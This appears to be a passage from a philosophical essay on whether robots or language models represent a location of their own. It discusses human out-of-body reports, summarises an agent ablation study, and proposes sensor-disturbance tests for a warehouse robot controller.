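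The goalpost camera had the same viewpoint before anyone put on the headset. Toida's brain turned the images into a sense of being there. A machine with a camera also senses from a particular place, but it represents its own location only if it uses the images, or some other signal, to work out where it is.

#### Several locations at once may be possible

The controller represents itself in two locations without contradiction and can act from both. It can drive A east while B lifts a box. The best human evidence that someone can experience being in two places at once is still Patient 2's report, which has other possible readings.

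The controller can't make her report more credible, because a computer can store two positions without anyone feeling located at either. Her report is equally weak evidence that a controller with two position estimates would feel it was in two places, since she had only one body.

How closely the two locations are connected also matters. In the warehouse, an obstacle detected from A's position changes B's route, so one process uses information from both places. The chatbot conversations that Shanahan describes run side by side without access to each other's memories. If two robots shared a model without access to each other's memories or a common map, it would be more natural to count them as two systems with one location each.

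#### Nobody has shown that a subject can have no location

The controller shows that a system can be capable without representing any location as its own. There is no independent reason to think that the controller experiences anything, so it does not show that the same is possible for a subject.

The human cases don't fill this gap. People who felt no body during an OBE usually still felt that they were somewhere, and Blackmore lost her sense of place and her sense of self at the same time.

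The evidence includes no case in which someone kept a sense of self while feeling located nowhere. Because all of it comes from human beings, it doesn't prove that every subject needs a location. Lacking a represented location therefore wouldn't rule out a language model as a subject. A chatbot's remark that it is "nowhere" doesn't supply the missing case either, since the remark is poor evidence of the chatbot's location and experience.

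### Testing for a represented location

In the human cases, doctors disturbed the brain and asked what changed. Researchers can do the same with machines, and can also cut a single connection or repeat a trial exactly.

*Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) gives a small example of the method, using a simulated agent on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent's "body" was a single hidden number that tended to rise near the top of the grid and fall near the bottom. The agent received only a compressed reading of this number, and it saw its surroundings more clearly towards the right. It also had a slowly changing internal state, which Pae calls its perspective, that kept a trace of its history and affected how it processed new inputs.

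Pae trained three versions of the agent, with 30 runs of each. One was complete. In another, Pae removed the training signal that connected predicted bodily changes to the choice of action. In the remaining version, the bodily signal could not update the perspective. After training, Pae lowered the bodily number for 20 steps and measured how far the perspective was displaced over the next 80:

| Version | Time in the top-right part of the grid | Displacement of the perspective |
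|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.0% | 0.25 |
| No link from predicted bodily change to action | 38.4% | 0.19 |
| No route from body to perspective | 70.1% | 0.04 |

The figures are medians. An agent that spent equal time everywhere would have been in the top-right part 11.1 per cent of the time.

All three versions learned to predict how their actions would change the bodily number. The agents without the link to action therefore had useful information that hardly guided their behaviour. The agents without a route from body to perspective behaved as well as the complete ones, although the disturbance had little effect on their perspective. A researcher looking for a represented location may likewise find that a network contains a position it doesn't use, or that good navigation doesn't depend on the internal variable the researcher has in mind.

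Pae's "perspective" is neither a position nor a viewpoint in the sense used for OBEs. The link to action also directly trained the agents to prefer moves that would raise the bodily number, so removing that link predictably made them worse at choosing such moves. Pae presents the design as a simple version of the structure that subjectivity might need, but the results provide no evidence that the agents experience anything.

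#### Disturbing the combined signal

A test on robot A could begin with a false signal from its wheels that adds five metres to their estimate of its position. If the cameras are working, this should make little difference. Suppose the camera estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the wheel estimate one of 1 m. Reliability-weighted averaging gives them weights of 100 and 1, so the combined estimate is wrong by 5/101 m, or about 5 cm. If the researchers then cover the cameras, the robot has only the wheel estimate, which is wrong by the full five metres.

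While the error lasts, the researchers would measure perception, action and report. To test perception, they would put a box in front of A and see where the system enters it on the map. To test action, they would send A to a shelf and see where it stops. To test report, they would ask the system how far A is from the north door. They should not ask for coordinates, because moving the map's origin would be enough to change those.

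| What shifts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Perception, action and report, all by about 5 m | They depend on one represented location |
| Perception and action, but not report | The system has a represented location, but the report comes from another source |
| Report only | The reported position does not guide the robot |
| Perception and action by different amounts | The system uses separate estimates for different tasks |

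Uncovering the cameras should restore all three. The researchers should also shift one shelf's stored position as a comparison, since a generally disrupted system might make errors of every kind. They could also follow Pae and block the estimate from reaching the driving commands while leaving it available for reports. If A kept driving accurately, its movements would depend on something other than the estimate.

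A language model that talks to the warehouse staff makes the report harder to interpret. If the model reads A's position from a log, its answers will shift by five metres whenever the logged position does. The test should then change A's own position estimate and the logged position separately. If the answers follow the log even when A is driving by a different estimate, the model is describing a position it read in the log.

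With both robots running, the researchers could adapt the click test for heautoscopy by making one sound in the warehouse and asking the controller how far away it was. The controller could correctly give two distances, one from each robot. Two distances from a patient would suggest two self-locations, but the controller could calculate both by subtracting each robot's position from the sound's, whether or not it had two self-locations.
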